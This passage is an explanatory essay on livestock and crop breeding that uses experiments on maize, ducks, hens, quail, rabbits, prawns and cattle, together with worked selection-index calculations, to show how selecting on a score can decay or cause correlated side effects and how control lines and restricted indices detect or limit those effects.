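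Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated fifteen cycles of selection in barley and found that which new plants the breeder added to the training data made little difference in the long run, as long as the breeder added some. But new data can't restore variation that has been lost. In *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection*, accuracy was very low after ten to twelve cycles, even with regular updates to the training data.

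Evidence from real animals covers fewer generations. Wolc and colleagues trained a predictor on 16 traits in a commercial line of laying hens. Its average accuracy was 0.43 in the next generation and 0.33 in the one after, then fell more slowly. After five generations, it was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, but about 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most. Accuracy has fallen less in pigs. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites a study of commercial herds by Hollifield and colleagues, which found that accuracy fell between the first and ninth generations after training by an average of 19 per cent for growth traits and 41 per cent for fitness traits.

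| Population | Rounds between first and last test | Accuracy lost | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maize | 30 | about 87% | 6–7% |
| Laying hens | 1 | 23% | 23% |
| Pigs, growth traits | 8 | 19% | 3% |
| Pigs, fitness traits | 8 | 41% | 6% |

The hens' figure is high because it covers only the first step, when most of the family information disappears. It also probably understates what would happen to a breeder who relied on the old predictor, because the company kept choosing its hens with newer information and the researchers only checked how well the old predictor would have ranked them.

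Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, wanted a traditional German maize to grow faster when young without ending up taller. They trained a predictor on 899 lines and used it unchanged for three cycles of selection, without new measurements. They did the whole experiment twice, then grew about a hundred lines from each cycle side by side in a field.

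The programme made young plants about two standard deviations taller than those in the original population. Most of the gain came in the first cycle, when the breeders were choosing among lines they had already measured. Between the first and third cycles of the first replicate, predicted height at the six-leaf stage rose by another 4 centimetres, but height in the field trials did not change significantly, so progress seems to have stalled. In the second replicate, height kept increasing by about 2.4 per cent a cycle.

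The accuracy for this trait was 0.41 in the original population. In the first replicate it was 0.24 in the second cycle and 0.28 in the third. In the second replicate it fell to −0.07 and then recovered to 0.39, which shows how uncertain these estimates are with a hundred lines per cycle. The −0.07 is indistinguishable from zero, so it isn't evidence of a reversal. The accuracy for flowering time, which the breeders did not select for, stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 throughout. This is the clearest result, because that accuracy should have fallen too if the passing of generations had been the main problem. Polzer and colleagues suspect that strong selection created new associations between markers and causal variants that were absent from the training lines.

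In another maize experiment with the same main title, *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, the selection intensity was about 2.2 in every cycle, but the response shrank after the first. The first selection was so narrow that the chosen plants carried only as much diversity as four or five unrelated ones, and the predicted values varied much less afterward. Three cycles were not too many, however, in *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat*, where yield measured in the field rose from 6.88 to 7.73 tonnes per hectare.

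In both the simulations and the field, progress usually stalls when the predictor is old. This is expected if the predictor's accuracy decays towards zero, because selection with zero accuracy is random. But the simulations were unlikely to produce anything worse than a stall, because they typically start with a predictor that works and give it a single trait to predict, without any variants like those for fear in the kennel. The difference between a stall and a worse result would matter to anyone who tried iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed several generations of human embryos in the laboratory by polygenic score. No child would be born in between to show whether the score still worked.

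### Effects that depend on other genes

A predictor can also go wrong because a variant's effect changes. Suppose a variant makes dogs less easily startled. It will help a great deal in a kennel of jumpy dogs, but hardly at all after ten rounds of selection, when few of the dogs startle anyway. The breeder's estimate was correct for the dogs she based it on, but she is now applying it to much calmer dogs.

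Geneticists call such dependence between genes epistasis. Wientjes and colleagues modelled it on yeast, where about 90 per cent of the genes that affect a trait interact with at least one other. They compared each variant's effect before selection with its effect fifty generations later. The correlation was only about 0.46 after genomic selection, but 0.95 when the breeder chose parents at random, so selection caused most of the change. The effects changed slowly at first, and the correlation was still about 0.90 after ten generations of genomic selection. For a breeder who plans three or four rounds, losing variation and family information is therefore a much greater risk than changes in the variants' effects.

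*Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data* reports simulations in which some kinds of interactions between genes released new variation as selection proceeded, so the trait improved more than it would have if the genes' effects had just added up.

### Eleven generations of ducks

In 1992 a research institute in Taiwan began selecting Brown Tsaiya ducks for the number of fertile eggs they laid after a single insemination. Farmers there cross these ducks with Muscovy drakes to produce mule ducks for meat, and they had to inseminate the females twice a week because fertility wore off quickly. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* (Cheng, Rouvier and colleagues, 2009) describes the result. The researchers kept an unselected control line so they could subtract any change due to feed, weather or handling. On average they bred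 from 29 per cent of the females and 17 per cent of the males.

The table shows how many more fertile eggs the selected ducks laid than the control ducks, next to the difference predicted from their estimated genetic values. The ducks initially averaged 4.23 fertile eggs.

| Generation | Observed difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 2.85 |
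| 11 | 4.36 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 3.83 | 4.14 |

The number of fertile eggs in the selected line had roughly doubled by the eleventh generation and showed no sign of a plateau. The observed figures fluctuated but stayed close to the predictions.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the same eggs contributed to both columns. Cheng and colleagues calculated the predictions afterwards, from the egg records of both lines in all the generations. They acknowledge that a standard forecast made from the accuracy of selection would have been higher than the result they got. They attribute the difference to chance and to their practice of passing over some of the best birds to avoid mating brothers with sisters.

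Still, the ducks did improve for eleven generations, and the maize experiments suggest why. The researchers chose parents using egg counts from each new generation, so they never had to rely on an old estimate. They also selected for fertile eggs, which was very close to selecting for the ducklings farmers wanted. Not every fertile egg hatches, so if selection had produced more fertile eggs with weaker embryos, the score would have risen without much benefit. But by the eleventh generation the selected ducks were hatching 2.79 more ducklings per insemination than the control ducks, from a starting average of 2.39. In the twelfth, an incubator fault spoiled part of the comparison, but among the eggs from later inseminations that year, 73 per cent of the fertile ones hatched in both lines.

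## Traits the score leaves out

Selecting birds by egg count, as the Taiwanese researchers did with their ducks, can also change how well they resist disease or how they treat their neighbours, which the count doesn't measure. The dog breeder could discover deafness by asking what else keeps a puppy quiet, but that question wouldn't lead her to a fall in litter size, because litter size doesn't affect how long a puppy stays quiet.

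When selecting on one trait changes another, geneticists call the change a correlated response. Some of these changes are welcome and others are harmful. According to Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), breeders usually notice the harmful ones only afterwards, because it takes a while to realise that the problems are not a coincidence.

### Predicting the response

The prediction depends on the genetic correlation, the degree to which the genetic influences on two traits vary together, which runs from −1 to 1. In standard deviations of the other trait:

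correlated response = selection intensity × √(heritability of the score) × √(heritability of the other trait) × genetic correlation

The first two terms give the selected parents' genetic lead in the score, in genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by the genetic correlation turns this into a genetic lead in the other trait. The remaining square root converts that lead into standard deviations of the measured trait. If the other trait is the score itself, the genetic correlation is 1 and the formula becomes the breeder's equation.

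*Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken* (Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues, 2024) gives heritability estimates for Kenyan chickens of 0.23 for egg number over the first 12 weeks of laying and 0.25 for the antibody response to vaccination against Newcastle disease, which often kills Kenyan flocks. The estimated genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.49. One round of selection on egg number, at an intensity of 1, raises egg number by 0.23 standard deviations, or about two eggs, and lowers the antibody response by 0.12 standard deviations (1 × 0.48 × 0.50 × −0.49 = −0.12).

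A loss that small would be hard to see in one generation. If nothing else changed, ten rounds of selection would lower the average antibody response by 1.2 standard deviations. Only about one hen in eight was originally below that level.

The breeder would not have seen the problem by comparing good layers with poor ones, because egg number and antibody response were almost uncorrelated in the living birds (−0.02). Good feeding and health may have hidden the genes' opposing effect, as a good upbringing did in the kennel with the fearful puppies.

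Miyumo and colleagues also simulated several breeding plans. Selecting only for production gave the largest total gain in money and reached its targets in the fewest generations, but it worsened feed efficiency and the antibody response. The money total favors this plan because it includes only the traits the plan sets out to improve.

### Why traits change together

A single variant can affect several traits. In the second half of the twentieth century, pig breeders selected for lean meat, and in several breeds this spread a mutation in a gene that controls the release of calcium inside muscle cells. Pigs with the mutation were leaner and more muscular. But in pigs with two copies, the stress of a fight or a lorry journey could make the muscles contract uncontrollably and overheat, often fatally. Their meat also tended to be pale and watery.

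The danger was easy to miss while the mutation was rare, because very few pigs had two copies. If 10 per cent of the copies of the gene in a randomly mating herd carry the mutation, 1 per cent of the pigs have two mutant copies. At 50 per cent, a quarter of them do. Breeders learned to find these pigs with the anaesthetic halothane, which made their muscles go rigid. This test missed most pigs with one copy, which could still pass on the mutation. In 1991 researchers identified the mutation, and breeders could then test for it directly and remove it.

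Two traits can be genetically correlated because a single variant affects both, or because separate variants affecting each trait lie close together on a chromosome. Recombination gradually separates neighboring variants, so a correlation that comes from linkage fades over the generations unless selection renews it. A correlation that comes from a single variant does not fade in this way.

Traits can also compete for energy or nutrients. A hen can use its feed to produce eggs, grow or fight an infection, and a variant that directs more of it to eggs leaves less for the rest. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) uses this idea to explain why highly productive animals may cope badly with unexpected demands. The review cites more than a hundred works on the side effects of selection on metabolism, reproduction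 and health in chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. Dairy cows, for example, became less fertile as their milk yield rose.

The review was designed to collect undesirable effects, so it shows how varied they are but not how often selection causes them. Scholtz, Roux and Schoeman (1990), in *An investigation into the consequences of selection for growth, size and efficiency*, came closer to measuring that frequency by surveying selection experiments published since 1938. For rodents and poultry, they found 26 experiments on body mass, 21 on growth rate and 13 on feed efficiency. Harmful effects were more frequent after selection for mass or growth than after selection for feed efficiency. But the feed-efficiency experiments had run for far fewer generations, so their side effects had less time to build up.

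Egg number and egg weight are a common example of competing traits. Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, bred one line of Egyptian hens for the number of eggs in their first 90 days of laying, a second line for egg weight, and a third at random. Over the generations they measured, hens in the first line averaged 58 eggs in those 90 days, compared with 22 in the random line. The first line's eggs were lighter, at 38.2 grams against 39.3, and the estimated genetic change in egg weight was −2.2 grams, but neither difference was statistically significant.

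The direction of the result agrees with many earlier studies, but chance could explain it in these hens. The first line also started laying about a month earlier than the random line, and young hens tend to lay small eggs. A farmer who sells eggs by weight would still have gained, because the first line produced 5.97 kilograms of eggs over the full record, compared with 4.29 kilograms for the random line.

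The same study shows that such predictions can be unreliable. Egg number had a genetic correlation of 0.46 with triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, so selecting for more eggs should have raised triglycerides. Instead, their estimated genetic level fell significantly, and by about as much as in the line selected for egg weight. Either the correlation was wrong or something other than selection on egg number lowered the level.

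### Muir's cages

The score can also leave out an animal's effect on others. Hens in shared cages peck at each other's feathers, and some peck their neighbours to death. Egg producers limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that could live together without either measure.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes an experiment he began in 1982 with White Leghorns from a commercial stock. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group, according to how long its members survived and how many eggs they laid. An unselected control line lived in single cages.

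| Yearly result in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4 per cent a generation. Egg weight did not change. Survival accounts for most of the extra eggs, since hens that lived for 348 days but laid at the original rate would have laid about 181 eggs each. By the sixth generation the hens died no more often than control hens kept in single cages, 9.1 per cent of which died, so fatal pecking had almost disappeared.

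Meanwhile, the company that supplied the original stock had kept selecting hens for individual output in single cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report a comparison between a later sample of this commercial line, Muir's line and the control. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the control hens the fewest. In cages of twelve, Muir's hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89 per cent of the commercial hens in the cages of twelve had died, compared with 54 per cent of the control hens and 20 per cent of Muir's.

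Muir and his colleagues concluded that individual selection had made the hens worse at living together. This explanation is plausible but not certain. A hen alone in a cage has no other hen to peck, so pecking cannot have raised her score, and the change must have come through genes that also affected laying, or by chance. The commercial line was not part of the experiment, its breeders had their own goals, and, as with Tryon's rats, there was only one line of each kind. Still, the gap in mortality was very large, and comparison with the control line suggests both that Muir's hens had improved and that the commercial hens had got worse.

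The birds' behaviour agrees with the death rates. A companion paper, Craig and Muir's (1996) *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the behaviour of all three stocks. In cages of twelve, the commercial hens fought the most and Muir's hens the least, with the control in between. The commercial hens also often differed from the other two stocks in tests of fearfulness and frustration. The researchers saw no differences in everyday behaviour between the stocks when young adults lived alone, so a breeder watching only hens caged alone would have had no warning.

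Muir's group called its line the "Kinder Gentler Bird", but tests did not fully support the name. When Craig and Muir set pairs of birds against each other, Muir's hens were no less aggressive than the control hens, and his males were more aggressive than the control males and tended to dominate them. Muir had selected for families of hens that survived and laid well in a shared cage, which did not make the birds peaceful in every situation, just as breeding rats for few wrong turns in one maze did not make them good at all learning. Muir's hens also survived heat better than both other stocks in shared cages, a welcome change that he had not planned.

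### Why a hen's own egg count is a poor score

Suppose nine hens share a cage, and one lays 20 more eggs a year than average because she drives the others from the feeder. If each of her eight cage-mates lays 4 fewer as a result, the cage loses 12 eggs overall. Her record is the best in the cage, partly because she has lowered the others. If a breeder fills a cage with nine hens like her, each gains 20 eggs by driving others from the feeder but loses 32 because they do the same to her, so every hen lays 12 fewer than the original average.

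Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the general model. In a cage of *n* animals, each has a genetic effect on its own result and another on each cage-mate's result. Its total value to the breeder is:

total value = effect on itself + (*n* − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

Let *D* be the variance of animals' effects on themselves, *C* the covariance between an animal's effect on itself and its effect on a cage-mate, and *V* the variance of total values. If the breeder selects animals on their own records, the response is proportional to:

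*r* × *V* + (1 − *r*) × (*D* + (*n* − 1) × *C*)

Here *r* is the relatedness of cage-mates, which is 0 for strangers, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.5 for full siblings. *V* is never negative, but the second part is negative if animals that do well for themselves do enough harm to others. When cage-mates are unrelated, only the second part remains, so selection can make the next generation worse. Keeping relatives together helps because an aggressive hen's sisters tend to be aggressive too, so the genes they share lower her own record.

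Selecting whole cages avoids the negative term, because a cage's total already includes what its members do to each other. Ellen and colleagues calculated how many more days hens in cages with cannibalism would survive after one round of selection at an intensity of 1.

| Hens and method | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, best individuals | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
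| Purebred, best cages | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Crossbred, best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Crossbred, best cages | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

Individual selection backfires only in the crossbred hens with unrelated cage-mates. The purebred hens that lived longest did not generally reduce their cage-mates' survival, so selecting the best individuals would have improved survival in the whole flock. Individual selection is even less likely to backfire in mink, because animals that bite others more also tend to receive more bites, with a genetic correlation of 0.90. A breeder who chose the mink with the fewest bite marks would therefore also be choosing those that bite least.

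Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, tested the effect of relatedness among cage-mates. They selected two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, keeping the birds in cages of sixteen. They used the same statistical method for both lines and changed only which birds lived together. Cage-mates all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. They counted a dead bird's weight as zero.

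Their estimates were 24.6 for *D*, −1.2 for *C* and 1.04 for the variance of a bird's effect on one cage-mate. Each bird affects fifteen others, so the variance of its summed effects is 15² × 1.04, or 234, almost ten times *D*. After allowing for the covariance, *V* is about 223. The expression above then comes to 6.6 for unrelated cage-mates and about 61 for half-siblings.

The experiment produced a similar contrast. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, where the increase was not significantly different from zero. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones.

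A breeder can estimate each bird's effect on itself correctly and still fail to increase weight by ignoring its effect on other birds. This happened in an earlier quail experiment by Muir, described in the rabbit study *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*. One line selected this way did not gain weight over 23 cycles, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. A second line, selected for total value, gained 0.52 grams per hatch. In the first line, the birds' own genes for growth improved while their effects on each other worsened, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

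*V* also explains why Muir's hens at first responded so strongly that the apparent heritability was above 1, as if the daughters had inherited more than their parents' entire advantage. This is possible only if each bird's genes affect the whole cage and not just its own record, because total values can then vary more than individual records do.

Later results in commercial hens have been more modest. Ellen and colleagues describe a programme that housed breeding candidates in single cages and chose them by the survival of their relatives in family cages. Hens selected for long survival outlived the controls by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. The breeders had to mate most birds before they knew much about survival, so they could not select very strictly. Deaths from cannibalism also depend heavily on light, crowding and climate. Choosing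 whole families also increases inbreeding because it leaves fewer families to breed from.

### Selecting for learning and for larger brains

Experiments on flies and fish have tested whether selecting on cognition makes other traits worse. Unlike Tryon's experiment, both used several lines in parallel. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one containing bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same flavours without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring.

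After about fifteen generations, the selected flies were clearly better at avoiding the flavour that had earlier been bitter. They also did better with new flavours, so they had not simply developed a preference for one fruit. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki then found that larvae from the selected populations consistently competed less well for food than larvae from the unselected ones.

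Crossing the selected populations with each other would have restored the larvae's vigour if inbreeding had weakened them, but it made no difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the disadvantage appeared in every selected population. The test did not require the larvae to learn, so the disadvantage came from having the ability to learn and not from using it. It matters less when food is plentiful, because the larvae then have little need to compete.

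Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for brain size relative to body size. They used three pairs of lines, selecting one line in each pair for larger brains and the other for smaller. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let the parents breed first and then kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest relative brain size, depending on the line. *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013) reports that after two generations the brains of the two kinds of line differed by about 9 per cent.

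Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning which number of symbols signalled food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, so the result fits the idea that they compete for it.

The evidence for the costs is stronger than the evidence for better cognition. Guts can be weighed and offspring counted, but one number task that only one sex passed is weak evidence about learning in general. Because the comparison was between large-brained and small-brained lines, some of the 19 per cent gap may come from increased fertility in the small-brained lines rather than reduced fertility in the large-brained ones. Neither experiment gives a genetic correlation that applies to other species, so researchers who ask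 whether selecting for intelligence would affect human health or personality have to estimate the correlations in people.

### Prawns that grew faster and survived as well

Faster growth might leave a prawn less energy for survival. Vu, Trong and Nguyen (2017), in *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase*, looked for this effect in giant freshwater prawns in Vietnam, using 106,696 records from eight generations. Selection had raised weight at harvest by about 7 per cent a generation. On average, only about a third of the prawns survived the months in the growing ponds. Survival was partly heritable (0.14), so selection for growth could have lowered it further.

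Selecting prawns for growth did not lower their survival. The estimated genetic difference in survival between the selected line and an unselected control was close to zero in every generation, and slightly in the selected line's favour. In five of the six generations that had a control group, selected prawns survived at a higher rate than control prawns. The selected line also survived better than wild prawns from the Mekong in the same ponds. Vu and colleagues attribute that advantage to adaptation to captivity, which the control prawns would have shared, rather than to selection for growth.

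The genetic correlation between weight and survival was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.09. With a heritability of 0.12 for weight, the formula predicts that survival will fall by about 0.01 standard deviations per round at a selection intensity of 1. But a true correlation of −0.28 would be just within two standard errors, and over seven rounds it would lower survival by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlation alone could not have ruled out a modest loss, so the comparison with the control line is the better evidence.

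Vu and colleagues cite similar results for tilapia and carp, but other studies of fish and shellfish have found moderate correlations between growth and survival, some positive and some negative. A breeder therefore can't safely use a correlation estimated in another species, or even in another stock of the same species, as the purebred and crossbred hens show. Her own estimate will also go out of date, because selection changes genetic correlations. The estimate also covers only the traits and ages she measured. The prawn study counted survivors from the time the young prawns entered the growing ponds, so it could not detect an effect on larval survival.

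## Checking whether the trait has moved, and correcting course

The Vietnamese researchers could tell that faster-growing prawns survived as well as before because they counted survivors without selecting for survival and raised an unselected line in the same ponds. A breeder has four such checks, listed here roughly in order of cost: a held-out measure, a battery of different tests, an unselected control line, and several selected lines bred in parallel.

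### Tests kept out of the selection

The dog breeder might have a friend walk each puppy down a busy street and rate its calmness, as a held-out measure. If quiet seconds rise for five generations and the street ratings do not, the extra quiet probably does not come from greater calmness. The check fails if deaf puppies also seem calm in traffic, because the street ratings would then rise with deafness too.

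Small changes are hard to see. With forty puppies in each generation, luck alone can easily produce a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two generations' averages. If calmness fell by 0.07 standard deviations a round, the breeder would need six or seven rounds to notice the drop, even with a perfect measure of calmness.

A battery of different tests can show which parts of a trait have changed, as Searle's did for Tryon's rats, but it also produces false alarms. If a breeder runs twenty tests and takes seriously any change that chance would produce one time in twenty, she should expect one false alarm on average even when nothing has changed.

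Neither kind of test can show why the dogs' results changed. The food may have improved, or the friend may have become a more generous judge. To rule out these explanations, the breeder needs a control line, because anything that affects both lines equally won't change the difference between them.

### Ten generations of rabbits

Rabbit breeders want large litters, and the number of eggs a doe releases limits her litter size. Researchers in Valencia therefore tried selecting on the number of eggs (Laborda, Mocé and colleagues, 2011, *Selection for ovulation rate in rabbits*). On the twelfth day of each doe's second pregnancy, they examined her ovaries by keyhole surgery to estimate the number of eggs released. They kept roughly the top 30 per cent and continued for ten generations. Litter size played no part in the selection, so it could serve as the held-out measure.

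The researchers had also frozen 467 embryos from the founding generation. *Selection for ovulation rate in rabbits* (Laborda, Santacreu and colleagues, 2012), a second paper with the same main title, reports on the rabbits bred from them. The researchers thawed the embryos, implanted them in 40 does, and bred the resulting rabbits for one more generation so that any effects of freezing would not distort the comparison. They then compared 54 does from this control line with 56 from the selected line, kept on the same farm and given the same feed.

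| | Control line | Difference in the selected line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs released | 14.4 | +2.1 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Embryos implanted | 11.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 to 2.0 |
| Share of implanted embryos born | 0.85 | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Kits born | 9.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 to 0.5 |

The selected does released more eggs (the score), but their litter size (the trait) stayed the same or perhaps fell slightly. Selecting directly on litter size usually adds about 1 per cent a generation, which would have come to about 0.9 kits in total. Counts taken between ovulation and birth suggest that some of the extra eggs became embryos, but that more embryos then died in the womb, probably because they were competing for space and nutrients.

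A frozen control line needs no cages for ten generations, changes less by chance than a living one, and can't be selected by accident. Many breeders have no control line and instead estimate genetic change with a statistical model, which uses pedigrees and records to separate the effects of inheritance from those of feed and season. The estimate then depends on the model. For the rabbits, the model gave a rise of 1.3 eggs, while the comparison with the control line gave 2.1.

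The two methods disagreed even about the direction of change in growth. Peiró, Quirino and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Response on Growth Traits and Their Variabilities*, weighed young rabbits from both lines to find out whether crowding in the womb had stunted them. According to the model, ten generations of selection had made the rabbits about 110 grams heavier at slaughter age. Compared with the control line, they were about 70 grams lighter, at an average weight of 1.77 kilograms. Peiró and colleagues concluded that growth had not changed, because both differences were below the 10 per cent they had decided in advance to treat as relevant. That conclusion is reasonable given their threshold, but a breeder with only the model would have had no reason to doubt that selection had made the rabbits heavier.

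### Several lines instead of one

The intervals in the table allow for chance in the sampling of does, but not for genetic drift. In a line like this one, with about ten males and fifty females, drift typically moves the average by half a genetic standard deviation in ten generations. Using the heritability of 0.17 that Peiró and colleagues estimated for ovulation rate, that is about 0.5 eggs, far too little to explain a rise of 2.1.

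The result for litter size is less certain. If a tenth of the variation in litter size is genetic, drift would typically move it by about 0.5 kits as well. With that allowed for, the experiment no longer clearly rules out that the same selection would usually add 0.9 kits. Four selected lines would have halved the effect of drift on their average and shown whether litter size stalled in all of them. Experiments on other species provide some of the missing evidence. Laborda and colleagues note that selection for ovulation rate had already failed to enlarge litters in pigs and mice.

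Some researchers select one line for high scores and another for low scores, which makes the difference between the lines larger. *Litter Survival Differences between Divergently Selected Lines for Environmental Sensitivity in Rabbits* (Agea, García and colleagues, 2019) compared a line selected for litters of uniform size with one selected for litters of variable size, and found that more kits survived to weaning in the uniform line. But there was only one line in each direction, so drift could have caused some of the difference, as in the comparison of Tryon's rats.

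Even ten replicate lines cannot show that the breeder is measuring the right thing, because deafness may spread in every line if she uses the barking test in all of them.

### Why a held-out measure wears out

Suppose the breeder is pleased with the street test and starts choosing puppies by the sum of their scores on both tests. As before, calmness accounts for half the variation in each test, and the two tests' distortions are unrelated.

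| Parents chosen by | Real lead in calmness | Lead implied by the street test |
|---|---|---|
| Barking test alone | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Sum of both tests | 1.31 | 1.96 |

The figures are in standard deviations, for a selection intensity of 1.6. The street test measures the chosen puppies' calmness correctly if the breeder didn't use it to choose them, because its distortions then average out across the group. If the breeder used it to help choose, puppies that did well on it by luck, or because they happen to like traffic, were more likely to be chosen, so the test overstates the group's calmness by half.

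The puppies chosen by both tests really are calmer, so using the street test to choose them is not a mistake. But once the breeder selects on the street test, it is no longer an independent check on whether her puppies are getting calmer, and she needs a new test for that.

A held-out measure can also become less reliable even if she never uses it to choose a dog. Suppose she tries ten versions of the barking test and keeps the one whose puppies do best on the street. If all ten versions are equally good, the winner will still look better than it is, by 1.54 standard errors on average. This is the optimiser's curse again, applied to breeding plans instead of puppies. She can limit this bias by checking the held-out measure rarely and by keeping another that she uses only at the end.

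### Weighting several traits

If the checks show that selection is harming a trait, the breeder can measure that trait and include it in the score. H. Fairfield Smith worked out how much weight to give each trait in plants in 1936, and Hazel (1943) extended the method to animals in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*. Hazel also reported that a properly weighted index is more efficient than improving one trait at a time or setting a separate cut-off for each.

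The Smith–Hazel index starts from what the breeder wants. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be an animal's genetic values for two traits, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be what a unit of each is worth. The aim is to raise the animal's total merit:

*H* = *v*₁*g*₁ + *v*₂*g*₂

She cannot observe *g*₁ and *g*₂, only the measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂, so she ranks the animals by an index:

*I* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

The best weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ are those that make *I* the most accurate prediction of *H*. At that point the prediction's error must be uncorrelated with both measurements, because otherwise she could improve the prediction by changing a weight. So *I* and *H* must have the same covariance with *x*₁, and the same covariance with *x*₂. Write *P* for the variances and covariances of the measurements and *G* for those of the genetic values. Then:

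*P*₁₁*b*₁ + *P*₁₂*b*₂ = *G*₁₁*v*₁ + *G*₁₂*v*₂

*P*₁₂*b*₁ + *P*₂₂*b*₂ = *G*₁₂*v*₁ + *G*₂₂*v*₂

With more traits there are more equations of the same form, which breeders write as *b* = *P*⁻¹*Gv*.

Van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, works an example with cattle. The traits are weight at weaning, with a standard deviation of 17 kilograms and a heritability of 0.40, and feed intake, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms a day and a heritability of 0.25. Their genetic correlation is 0.5 and the correlation between the measurements is 0.2. A kilogram of weight is worth 1, and a kilogram of daily feed costs 4. The equations become:

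289*b*₁ + 6.8*b*₂ = 115.6 − 4 × 5.38 = 94.1

6.8*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ = 5.38 − 4 × 1 = 1.38

The solution is *b*₁ = 0.331 and *b*₂ = −0.218, so the breeder multiplies each animal's weight by 0.331 and subtracts 0.218 for every kilogram it eats in a day. At a selection intensity of 1, one round adds 6.68 kilograms of weight and 0.28 kilograms of daily feed. Feed intake rises despite its negative coefficient because heavier cattle tend to inherit larger appetites.

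Selecting on the index is worth 5.55 per round. Selecting on weight alone adds 6.80 kilograms of weight and 0.32 of feed, which is worth 5.54, so measuring feed gains the breeder almost nothing. If feed cost 10 instead of 4, the index would be worth 4.8 and selection on weight alone 3.6. An index is worth using when the traits conflict and the trait that would otherwise be ignored matters a lot.

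### Holding one trait constant

A breeder may want to stop a trait from getting worse without putting a price on it. *Restricted Selection Indices* (Kempthorne and Nordskog, 1959) introduced an index for this purpose, which uses the best weights among those that leave the chosen trait unchanged.

In van der Werf's example, keeping feed intake constant means choosing *b*₁ and *b*₂ so that 5.38*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 0. Weight then rises by 4.76 kilograms a round, compared with 6.93 for the best index that ignores the cost of feed.

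Although the restriction doesn't specify an economic weight, *Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis and Lamkey, 2021) points out that the calculation also yields the weight that would have produced the same result in an ordinary index. For the cattle, this weight is −9.2.

| Value of 1 kg of daily feed | Change in weight (kg) | Change in daily feed (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.93 | +0.40 |
| −4 | +6.68 | +0.28 |
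| −9.2 | +4.76 | 0 |
| −16 | +0.66 | −0.34 |
| −20 | −0.93 | −0.43 |

Van der Werf thought that any value beyond −1 overstated what feed costs. If so, a farmer who insists on constant intake is giving up more than two kilograms of weight a round to save feed worth much less. The same check is useful whenever a breeder starts with the changes she wants instead of with values.

*Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits* (Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. Cattle produce methane, a greenhouse gas, as they digest. The study used data from 359 steers on one Scottish research farm, 287 of which spent three days in sealed chambers that measured their methane. More than half the variation in methane was genetic, so selection could lower emissions quickly. But the genetic correlation between methane and daily weight gain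 was 0.58, largely because both rise with the amount an animal eats.

Nguyen and colleagues predicted that if breeders kept the 10 per cent of animals with the lowest genetic values for methane, methane would fall by 20.6 per cent in one generation, but daily gain would fall by 9.7 per cent and carcass weight by 4.9 per cent. They then subtracted from each animal's methane value the part predicted by its genetic values for growth and carcass weight. Selecting on the remainder, which they call residual methane, amounts to using a restricted index. It would lower methane by 13.7 per cent and feed intake by 4.8 per cent, with no clear change in growth or carcass weight. Protecting growth would therefore make the methane reduction about a third smaller.

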